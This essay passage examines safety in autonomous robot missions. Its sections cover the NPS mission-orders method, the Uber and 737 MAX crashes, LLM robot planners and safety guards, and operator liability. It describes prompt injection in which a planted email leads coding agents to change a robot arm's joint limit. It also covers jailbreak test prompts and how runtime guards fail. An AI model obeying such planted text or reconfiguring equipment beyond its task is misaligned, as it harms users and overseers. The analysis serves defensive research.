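The lifeboat and pirate diagrams also include a default rule that would be dangerous at such a checkpoint. If planners define no branch for failure, the robot takes the branch for success. This may do little harm after a search, when the next goal could be the same either way. But if a planner forgot to draw the branch for a refused request to attack, and the software treated the refusal as a failure, the robot would attack. The hospital-ship diagram includes a branch for refusal. For other missions, software could reject any orders that include a request for permission but don't specify what the robot does if the request is refused and what it does if there is no reply.

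The person at the checkpoint may be deceived too. If their screen shows only a warship's signals and the label "foe", they have the same false evidence as the robots, and their approval adds very little. They need information from another source, such as the harbour's list of berths or a camera image. Hospital ships are white with large red crosses, so a clear picture would probably be enough to identify one. Getting a clear picture is much easier in port by day than at sea by night, and the response in the diagram has to be rapid, which leaves little time to check.

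Deception can also make an enemy look like a friend. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a disguised small boat attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. Brutzman and colleagues write that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. A requirement to confirm a target's identity protects friends who are mistaken for enemies, but it can delay the defence against a disguised attacker.

Brutzman and McGhee claim in their diagram that the constraints also speed up the defence. They might speed up finding the real intruders, since the constrained orders begin a search for them. But the diagrams contain no timings, and the constrained swarm must complete two more steps before it can fire.

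### What the authors' own simulations can show

The authors wrote both the opponent's trick and the orders that defeat it, and they say they designed all four missions narrowly to illustrate particular features of the method. The 2020 report refers to simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions but says they all still need demonstrations. Brutzman's September 2020 slides mark the simulation of the sailor-overboard mission as still being updated.

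Simulations like these are good for finding gaps in orders. Even drawing the missions helped. The pirate diagram still includes the authors' questions, such as whether the robot needs a separate task for keeping its distance while it classifies a vessel.

The hospital-ship case shows that a refusal at the checkpoint leads to the right branch. It doesn't show how often a real robot would recognise the ship, how often a hurried officer would refuse, or how well the orders would work against a trick that the authors had not thought of. Testing the last of these would require a separate team to invent the trick and keep it secret from the people who write the orders. Brutzman and colleagues do recommend tests that try to provoke robots into breaking their constraints.

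### The Uber crash in Tempe

Brutzman and colleagues argue that the third outcome, "constraint", requires mission software to constantly track its situation. They write that requiring such software "could possibly have prevented loss of human life" in recent accidents. They don't name the accidents, but the obvious candidates are the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. To judge the claim, we need to know whether anyone had written a constraint that covered the danger, whether the system could detect that it was about to violate that constraint, and whether it had a safe fallback.

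On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software interpreted her as the car approached at about 44 mph.

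| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
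| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's engineers had designed the software to avoid anything on a predicted collision course, which was a constraint of sorts, but the design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber could easily have foreseen this danger. It trained its safety drivers, who were there to take over in an emergency, to watch for jaywalkers, and several of them told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

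The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never identified her as walking across the road. The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision, when about 22 m remained.

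The software then waited for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. The engineers had specified only an alert and a gradual slowdown for that case, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the car had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at a little under 20 mph, assuming the brakes took full effect immediately.

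Neither of the other possible fallbacks worked. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. Uber had set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

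Uber's software already had something like a third outcome, since it could declare an emergency and respond differently. But it declared the emergency too late and responded poorly, and adding a branch to the orders would not have fixed either fault.

An NPS-style exception might have helped, because it can cover uncertainty as well as danger. If the classification of an object near the road changes several times in three seconds, it could reasonably count as uncertain, and the car could slow down as a fallback. The car would then also slow down for some harmless objects, the kind of false alarm that Uber was trying to avoid.

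After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

The crash also suggests how a human checkpoint can fail. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console, and the NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation. The naval checkpoint has a safer default if silence counts as a refusal, because the swarm then holds its fire unless a person agrees, whereas the car kept going unless a person intervened. Still, someone who has approved dozens of correct requests may stop examining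 them, and would then be likely to approve a false one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions when its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was already high. According to NTSB testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing responded partly by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS worked much like a runtime monitor with a fallback. When the measured angle passed a threshold, it adjusted the tail to bring the nose down.

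On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Indonesian investigators found that MCAS got its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty (KNKT, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). The sensor was off by 21 degrees and had caused the same trouble on the previous day's flight (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019).

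A second 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, again attributes the loss of control to false data from a single sensor. Ethiopia's final report also blamed repeated MCAS commands, but AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* notes that the NTSB contested that report.

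MCAS acted when the reading from one sensor passed a written threshold for the angle of attack. Its designers had not required a second sensor to agree, so MCAS could not distinguish a steep angle from a broken sensor. The aircraft carried a second sensor, but only as a standby. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a single sensor was acceptable because the safety analysis had classed MCAS as non-hazardous.

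The crew was the fallback. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on the control column, but according to the NTSB's safety recommendations, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. According to SKYbrary, the crew of the Ethiopian flight could not recover without a suitable procedure or training.

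A third outcome is more convincing here than in Tempe. The software could have compared the two sensors, treated a large disagreement as an exception, and left the tail alone while it alerted the pilots. The aircraft does not need MCAS in normal flight, so doing nothing would have been a safe fallback. Boeing's eventual changes are similar. Sassofia (2020), an aviation training company, summarised proposed software that would use both sensors. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* adds that the disagreement warning is now always enabled, and that the flight computer can detect and stop false commands to the tail.

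But the accidents also show how a monitor can create a new danger. MCAS was meant to handle a particular flight condition, and it brought down two aircraft by responding when that condition did not exist. Before adding a monitor to a robot, engineers should work out what the monitor's fallback would do if a false alarm kept recurring. For example, an underwater robot that surfaced at every false leak warning could come up repeatedly in a shipping lane.

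### Unlisted situations

Planners cannot list everything that might happen on a mission. A general exception branch gives the robot something to do in a situation they missed, but only if the robot detects that something is wrong. It may not, because unlisted situations often resemble listed ones. In Tempe, the software repeatedly classified a woman crossing the road as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane, which called for no response.

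Planners can anticipate situations they would otherwise miss by asking people who already work in the area. Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, but the software's design did not reflect what they knew. For a mission at sea, fishing crews and harbour pilots may know about hazards that are not on any chart. Planners can also review every use of the exception branch and every human intervention, and add branches for the causes they find.

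### False readings, by accident or by design

Random faults and deliberate deception need different defences. A separate second sensor works well against random faults, but an opponent who knows about both sensors will try to deceive both.

Ordinary trials are a poor test of how well a robot resists deception. A ship detector might be right 99% of the time when nobody is trying to fool it, but wrong every time an opponent uses one particular trick. An opponent who discovers the trick can keep using it until the defenders notice. A swarm offers no extra protection if all its robots run the same software, since one false signal can deceive them all at once. Using different kinds of evidence, such as radio signals, camera images and port records, would protect the defenders better because faking all of them is harder.

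### Constraints that hold while people die

Harm is hardest to detect in advance when every constraint is satisfied. The unconstrained swarm had authority to attack, and the signals were above its threshold. Uber's software followed its specified emergency procedure. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* lists the Indonesian investigators' findings, including that the use of a single sensor met all certification requirements. That approval relied on assumptions about how crews would respond. The assumptions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. A monitor that checked only these requirements would have detected no violation.

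Before approving a mission, reviewers can take each constraint, assume it holds throughout, and try to describe a disaster that could still happen. Under the rule that a human must authorise lethal force, for example, a commander might give permission days too early or rely on false information from the robots. Reviewers could then require that permission expire after ten minutes and rest on at least one piece of evidence from another source. Both conditions have yes-or-no answers, so they fit the NPS method. They would also prevent some justified counterattacks, especially when communications are poor, and the operator would have to decide whether the added protection was worth that risk.

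## Missions that a language model assembles from robot skills

Planners can't list every danger in advance, but a language model trained on much of what people have written might recognise one they missed. Many robots now use such a model, though its main job is usually to write the mission. A person types or says what they want, and the model chooses skills from a library and puts them in order. This makes robots much easier to use, but the operator approves only a sentence and may never see the plan that the robot carries out.

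### From a request to a plan

A skill is a task the robot can do. It resembles an NPS primitive behaviour, except that engineers may never have specified or tested it properly. If a robot of this kind took on the search-and-sample mission, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Developers describe each skill to the model as a function, such as search(area), sample(area) or goto(place).
2. The operator types "Check Area A for pollution and bring back some water."
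3. Software sends the model this request, the list of skills, and a map or the latest camera images.
4. The model replies with a function call, such as search(Area A), or with a short program that makes several calls.
5. The robot runs the skill, and the software sends the model the result and new images.
6. The model makes another call, and so on until it reports that the task is complete.

Two projects from the early 2020s established this pattern. In SayCan, a language model helped pick the next skill from a fixed list, and a separate estimate of what the robot could do from its current position ruled out unrealistic choices. In Code as Policies, a language model wrote code that called the robot's functions, so its plans could include loops and calculations.

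*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a newer planner from Google DeepMind. Its skills can include learned action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The planner watches video of the work and can retry a step that fails, but it still has difficulty judging progress. When tested on which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to, it was right 57.4% of the time. Some of the errors may be small, but a planner that overestimates progress will start the next skill too early.

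Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that humanoid robots running one such system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had sorted metal brackets into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants by November 2026, with 96% success in a pilot. If each step succeeded at that rate and failures were independent, a five-step mission would succeed about 82% of the time.

General-purpose models can also control robot arms without being trained on them. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well at placing a block in a bowl but poorly at fitting puzzle pieces. In another test, it succeeded much more often than a dedicated action model but took about 285 times as long per call.

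Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of that planner, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work. Such work includes transport and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably kill someone or damage property, so a search beside a shipping lane would almost certainly be covered.

### Where this breaks the three requirements

Semantic correctness requires the operator to understand the whole mission. The instruction "Check Area A for pollution and bring back some water" does not specify what the robot should do if the sampler jams, so the model decides when that happens. A person can check every transition in an NPS mission graph, but there is no finite table of a language model's transitions to check, because its next step may depend on the wording of the request, everything that has happened so far and every object in the camera image.

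Consistent clarity fails because the model writes the plan after the operator approves the request, so a digital signature on the request would not help. The same request can also produce a different plan on another day because the scene has changed, the provider has updated the model, or the model's output is partly random.

Text written by other people can also change the plan. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents that controlled a robot arm. These agents are language models that can run programs, read files and use the web. In one task, the agent is doing a legitimate job when it reads an email with the false claim that a joint can turn only 40 degrees. The agent may then change the robot's configured limit from 320 degrees to 40, which restricts every later mission until someone notices. Planted instructions like this one succeeded in nine or ten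 of 11 tasks with each model tested.

The full test had 36 tasks. Some involved malicious users, and others involved ordinary requests that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. Between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its settings. The agents rarely noticed the danger, and none refused or asked for confirmation. Every task contained a trap, so these figures don't measure how often everyday requests go wrong.

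Assembling skills into an executable mission requires skills that engineers have good reason to trust. A learned action model may have no written specification, and its success on some tasks may not carry over to new ones. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google had trained the system specifically for every task in its demonstration video.

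Zhu and colleagues tested two commercial services that supply learned control for robots that are new to the services. Each service had 39 simulated runs. The Dream API caused no harm but safely completed only 28% of its runs. PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59% of its runs and safely completed none. The researchers had to adapt the tasks and robots to the services, so the results may not be typical. Still, an operator who found RoboAPI in the skill library would have no basis for trusting it.

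### Six current models on dangerous tasks

Zhu and colleagues also wrote RoboRisk, a test of whether language models direct robot arms safely. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm, in five categories:

- The request itself is harmful, such as putting a phone in water.
- The request is fine but the obvious route is not, such as carrying a drink over a laptop.
- Something changes during the task, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell.
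- A note or screen in the scene contains instructions from someone other than the user.
- The robot has to remember an earlier fact, such as an allergy or that a pan is hot.

The table shows how often each model caused harm, first without protection and then with LEASH, the researchers' own safety system. People judged the outcomes, and harm includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

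| Planner | Simulation, unprotected | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, unprotected | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

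Some of the harm came from clumsy control rather than bad decisions. Grok 4.7 hit the table and a camera, and the researchers kept GPT-6 Luna off the real arm because its movements were unpredictable. Planted instructions rarely worked on the other four models, in sharp contrast to Sun and Zhang's results. RoboRisk put the instructions on notes and screens in front of the robot, while Sun and Zhang put them in emails, software updates and messages from the robot's own driver, which an agent may have more reason to believe.

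LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy and adds three safety gates. The first covers the request, the second covers each proposed action, and the third covers a release or pour just before it happens. At each gate, a fast model uses the camera images to assign a safety score, and the robot may proceed only if the score is above a threshold. The gates added less than 2% to the average running time with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

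The improvement is large, but the gates may not account for all of it. The unprotected planners did not have the safety policy, and the researchers did not test a planner with the policy but not the gates. According to their logs, the first gate blocked only about half of the harmful requests in simulation, and the planner refused the rest. With weaker planners, more unsafe actions got through. LEASH therefore works best with a planner that is already fairly safe, but an operator would want a guard that still works when the planner fails.

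Thirteen runs without harm are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. For GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless simulated runs, the upper limit is between 1% and 3%, depending on how much weight we give to repeated runs of the same task. The people who designed the guard also designed the test, so the guard may do less well on dangers they did not think of.

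### A guard with a proof

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks plans with temporal logic instead of a safety score. Its designers gave it three rules in English: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, separate from the planner, applies these rules to the robot's current map. If the map shows a person in Region 2, for example, the model might write

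always ¬goto(Region 2),

where ¬ means "not". RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules into one specification:

φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾.

RoboGuard then turns this specification into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, action by action. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the specification. The model that writes the specification's formulas never receives the user's request, so a user can't directly prompt it to drop a rule.

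The researchers tested RoboGuard against seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. The planner used GPT-4o, a much older model than those in RoboRisk. Without the guard, it carried out 1.3% of harmful requests when users stated them plainly and 92.3% when an automated attack disguised them. RoboGuard cut the rate for disguised requests to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's map and formulas. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

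On a real wheeled robot, the guard cut the success rate of disguised requests from 100% to 0%. The test used 35 harmful requests, so the true rate with the guard could still be as high as 8%.

RoboGuard comes with a proof that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed, but φ_safe is itself written by a language model. If that model doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon, φ_safe will contain no formula about the hammer, and RoboGuard will allow a plan to fetch the hammer for an attacker. Ravichandran and colleagues traced the guard's failures to missing or inadequate formulas.

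One of their experiments shows that the proof by itself guarantees little about safety. The experiment compared three versions of the system in the simulated office building, and the proof applied equally to all of them. Against the normal version, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. That rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

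RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The guard let the robot explore because the map showed no people, then blocked the plan once the robot had found someone. Both decisions were sensible, but if the robot had mistaken the person for a pillar, the guard would have had no grounds to block the plan.

Earlier guards, including Safety Chip, required people to list the constraints by hand. Ravichandran and colleagues count this as a drawback, because nobody can write rules in advance for every place a robot might go. For the NPS group's purposes, it is partly an advantage, because an operator can read and approve a list of constraints but can't approve in advance the formulas that a model will write during the mission. A reasonable compromise would be to enforce the operator's constraints throughout and let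 the model add restrictions but never remove any.

### Translating English into temporal logic

Even when an operator writes the constraints, a person or a program has to translate them into logic. Language models now almost always produce formulas with valid syntax, but they are less reliable at capturing what the constraints mean.

| Source | Formulas with valid syntax | Formulas with the intended meaning |
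|---|---|---|
| *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model without help | 10% | 7% |
| The same model with LTLGuard's checks and examples | 93% | About 40% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a purpose-built translator | 94% | 28% |
| General models from 2024 in the same test, with five examples | 75% to 80% | 13% to 15% |

These figures probably understate what the best current models can do, because they come from small or old models. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that recent models translated most of its requirements perfectly or almost perfectly, but the remaining errors were persistent. For one requirement, the models often reversed an "if-then". For another, which let one user talk while the others could only listen, they often covered the talker or the listeners but not both.

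A reversed "if-then" could be disastrous for an underwater robot. Suppose the operator writes "Surface only if no ship is within 1,000 m." With "clear" meaning that no ship is that close, the correct formula is

always (surface → clear).

The reversed version is

always (clear → surface).

This formula requires the robot to surface whenever the sea is clear but does not stop it from surfacing under a ship. Both formulas are syntactically valid and self-consistent, so the usual automatic checks would accept either.

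A model can mistranslate even a short sentence. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models made more errors as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English had a less consistent effect. An operator could catch the reversed rule by seeing that it allows a run in which the robot surfaces 200 m from a ship.

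### The ASIMOV tests

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first in a series of Google DeepMind safety tests named after Isaac Asimov. It also proposed "constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language that a model writes from examples of undesirable situations and then amends to do better on the test. This is convenient for developers, but an operator would have to approve the rules again after each amendment.

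ASIMOV-2.0 added tests of whether models recognise the risk of injury, notice danger developing in a video and stay within a particular robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models are now more than a year old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

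ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether a planner refuses unsafe skill calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help is a good response in a factory, but not for a submerged robot with nobody to ask.

ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November, with 1,500 prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Press reports give different figures for Google's results. Infobae reports that a system supervised by Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the prompts, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8%, up from 73.5%. Both reports show a large improvement, but the gap between 99.5% and 98.8% matters if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent chance of success,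 at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time at 99.5% resistance and 70% of the time at 98.8%.

Google also designs its models to stop work when a person enters the robot's area. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". People working near such a robot still need conventional protection, such as a certified sensor that cuts the power.

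### Showing the operator the plan

Guards reduce the danger from a bad plan, but the operator still doesn't know what the plan is. The simplest remedy is to have the model write the whole mission graph before launch. Software can check the graph for loops and missing branches and print it in English. The operator then rehearses the runs, corrects the graph and signs it, and the robot follows the signed version without consulting the model again. It doesn't matter much that a model wrote the first draft, because the operator has approved the final mission.

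The model will have filled many gaps in the original request, and the operator should see those choices first. For the water sample, the software could list "if the sampler fails, go home" as a choice the model made because the request did not cover it. This would direct attention to the choices most likely to differ from what the operator wants. Operators would still tend to approve whatever looks reasonable, perhaps more so when the plan reads well and they are in a hurry.

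*Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a maritime system in which a language model turns an operator's typed request, such as "inspect the port side of the hull", into structured tasks. A readable behaviour tree organises the tasks, and underwater vehicles carry them out. The operator is supposed to be able to inspect and change the tree. One vehicle can also follow another under learned control, keeping its place in formation and the point of interest in view.

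The researchers tested only parts of this system. They tested the language interface in simulation, and the learned control by pairing a real vehicle in a lake with a simulated one and a virtual ship's hull. A person steered the leading vehicle with a joystick. The researchers assumed clean sensor data and did not model how sound carries messages through water. They report that the follower kept formation and avoided obstacles, but they give no success rates.

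The behaviour tree was not yet working with the rest of the system, so the researchers set the mission phases by hand. The tests therefore don't show whether the model's tasks would be turned into a correct tree, or whether an operator would spot a mistake in it. An operator who is accountable for the mission most needs these two things tested.

### Letting the model choose between approved branches

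If the graph is fixed before launch, the model can't use later observations to change it. Planners could instead let the model choose between branches that the operator has already approved. For example, if a robot in the search-and-sample mission fails to get a sample in Area A, the model could choose whether to send it home or have it try Area B first, based on the remaining charge and what the robot has found so far.

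Without ethics checks, the extra choice increases the number of runs in the rehearsal only from six to eight. From Goal 2, there are two runs if sampling succeeds, two if it fails and the model chooses Area B, and two if it fails and the model chooses to go home. The other two runs follow a failed search of Area A.

The operator can foresee every branch the model could choose, though not which one it will choose. This supports the NPS argument about responsibility only if the operator would accept any of those branches, even if the model chose it for poor reasons. A choice between trying Area B and going home probably meets this condition, but a choice between attacking and holding fire does not. Software outside the model must also reject any reply that is not on the list of permitted branches.

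### Should AI run the top level of a mission?

The NPS group accepts AI inside a primitive behaviour, where engineers can measure its reliability and a time-out can end it, but does not want AI deciding the course of the mission. Current evidence supports much of this position, though not quite for the group's original reasons. Today's models can plan far better than the software on Phoenix could, and engineers can prove some useful things about systems that reason from rules. But an operator still can't foresee what an unrestricted planner will do, and unprotected planners still cause harm too often.

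The NPS design also resists planted instructions. Its top level receives only "success", "failure" or "constraint" from the level below, so instructions planted in an email cannot add a goal or change a branch. At worst, they might cause a behaviour to report the wrong outcome, and the mission would still take a branch that the operator had read.

But this narrow channel leaves out information that could prevent harm. If nobody wrote a constraint about animals, a robot following a fixed graph would lower the dumbbell onto the cat, whereas a planner that can interpret the scene might stop. GPT-6 Astra with LEASH avoided harm in every simulated task of this kind, which is an advantage over a fixed list of constraints.

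An NPS mission could gain some of this advantage by using a model as another runtime monitor, which could stop a goal but not create one. The model would check from the scene whether the current goal still appears safe. Like the gates in LEASH, it would compare a score with a threshold to produce a yes or no, and a "no" would send the mission down the constraint branch.

The drawback would be more false alarms. In the tests on the real arm, four of the five models with LEASH safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks. The two they never completed were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Sometimes the robot declined the task or never began it. Such caution is tolerable in a kitchen, where the person can pick up the knife, but a robot at sea might abandon a rescue because people were nearby.

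Keeping AI inside individual behaviours does not make it safe either. RoboAPI, which controls movement and leaves the mission to others, caused harm in most of its runs. A coding agent with web access would be as vulnerable to planted instructions when running inside the "Search Area A" behaviour as when directing the whole mission. Wherever engineers put a model, they need to limit what it can read and which actions it can start, and test it under mission conditions.

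UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which a submerged vehicle or any other robot out of contact can't reach. Google also has a model that runs on the robot, but Parada describes it as turning instructions into movement, and a separate model does the planning. An underwater robot would need a planner or monitor small enough to run on board, and the results for larger models would not apply to it. For now, the best use of a large model on such a mission is to help write the orders before launch, while the operator can still read and reject them.

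## Who is responsible when an approved mission causes harm

A robot can run exactly the mission its operator approved, using only behaviours that passed their tests, and still injure someone. The NPS group wants a named person to answer for the injury. Whether this is fair depends on what the operator could have known before launch, and on whether answering for the injury means explaining a mistake, paying compensation or going to prison.

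Suppose a robot has orders to search Area A for divers and then collect sediment by dropping a heavy steel tube into the seabed. The search behaviour found the diver in all 299 trials. This time it reports that the area is clear, the robot drops the tube, and the tube breaks a diver's arm. The diver was using a rebreather, which recycles exhaled gas and gives off few bubbles. All the divers in the trials used ordinary equipment, and the detector had learned to recognise their bubbles. The robot was out of contact with the operator, and it took the correct branch of the mission at every step.

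### The argument for holding the operator responsible

The NPS group's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fairly answer for outcomes that they could have foreseen and prevented.
2. An operator who has rehearsed every run knows which goal will follow each outcome.
3. A trusted behaviour either does its task or reports that it could not.
4. Nothing changes the orders between approval and execution.
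5. The operator can therefore foresee how the mission will go, and can prevent harm by correcting the orders or refusing to launch.
6. The operator can therefore take moral and legal responsibility for what the robot does.
7. If a behaviour did not deserve the operator's trust, its manufacturer or programmer answers for the flaw.

Step 3 does not hold for the diver's injury, because the search failed but reported success. The operator knew that the robot would drop the tube after a clear search, but had no particular reason to think this search would be wrong. In such cases, step 7 passes responsibility to the makers.

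Blaming the code makes sense only if the behaviour is flawed. The 299 trials support a claim of 99% reliability, and a search that misses one diver in 100 would be consistent with that claim. Somebody decided that 99% was good enough for dropping a steel tube near people, and that decision may deserve more blame than anything in the code.

In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues claimed more narrowly that, once people have tested the orders exhaustively, the mission specialist who approves them can reasonably accept legal accountability for any errors in them. This is much easier to defend, because the specialist could have found those errors by reading the orders. By this standard, the operator would answer for relying on a single search before a dangerous step, but not for the detector's weakness with rebreathers.

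### Liability for what nobody foresaw

In its 2017 draft, the group writes that legal or moral liability assumes the people involved could reasonably foresee the outcome. It also writes that anyone who deploys an unmanned system capable of lethal action is liable for what the system then does, "even if unforeseen". The draft counts collisions as a form of lethality, so the second statement probably covers the steel tube as well as armed robots.

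A charitable reading can reconcile these statements, because an outcome can be unforeseen by the operator but foreseeable to a careful person. Holding a careless operator liable for such an outcome is reasonable. But this reading does not cover harm that even a careful person would have missed, and the draft makes no exception for it.

Taken literally, "even if unforeseen" would make most of the group's argument unnecessary. The operator would be liable for the injury to the diver's arm whether they had rehearsed every run or launched an untested robot with unreadable orders. Rehearsals and trials would still prevent injuries, but they would no longer explain why holding the operator liable is fair.

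The group also compares its approach to vicarious liability, the legal principle that an employer pays for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. The comparison fits badly. The employer generally has to pay even after taking every precaution, so liability does not depend on the foresight that the group emphasises. Liability also falls on the employer, which here would be the navy, rather than on the officer who gave the order. Finally, the principle requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, which a robot cannot do.

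### Blame, guilt, compensation and explanation

"Moral and legal responsibility" covers at least four kinds of responsibility, which require different amounts of foresight. The group often writes as if they were all the same.

| | What it involves | What the person must have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Others can fairly resent what the person did | The danger, or enough warning signs that a careful person would have noticed it |
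| Criminal guilt | The state can punish the person | Usually the harm itself or a serious risk of it, though for some offences gross carelessness is enough |
| Civil liability | Somebody has to pay compensation | For negligence, that this kind of harm could happen; for strict liability, nothing |
| Duty to explain | Somebody has to find out what happened and report it | Nothing, but the person needs records and access to the people involved |

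Navies already treat command responsibility and criminal guilt separately, so a captain can lose command over something that no court would punish. In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. The Navy removed him from command and later issued a letter of censure, but in 2019 it dropped the criminal charges. The NPS group draws on this tradition when it cites naval command as its model.

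The injured diver deserves an explanation even if everyone was careful, and the duty to explain is the easiest to assign. The operator can explain why the mission relied on one search, and the engineers can explain what the trials covered.

Compensation need not wait for proof of fault. The diver needs medical care whoever made the mistake, and a navy or manufacturer can insure against such payments far more easily than a single officer can. Some product law already separates compensation from fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly including software. Under it, injured people have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

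Blame depends on what a careful operator would have asked. If the chart showed a military diving school beside Area A, the operator should have asked whether the trials included rebreathers. Criminal guilt is unlikely unless someone knew about the weakness and launched the mission anyway.

People sometimes accept responsibility without having been careless. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

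The NPS group wants operators to take responsibility in much the same way. But Ramos judged a particular target using current reports from people who could have answered questions, whereas the robot's operator approved the drop before anyone knew who would be in the water. Ramos concludes that people must keep making lethal decisions in close combat on land, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places such as the open ocean.

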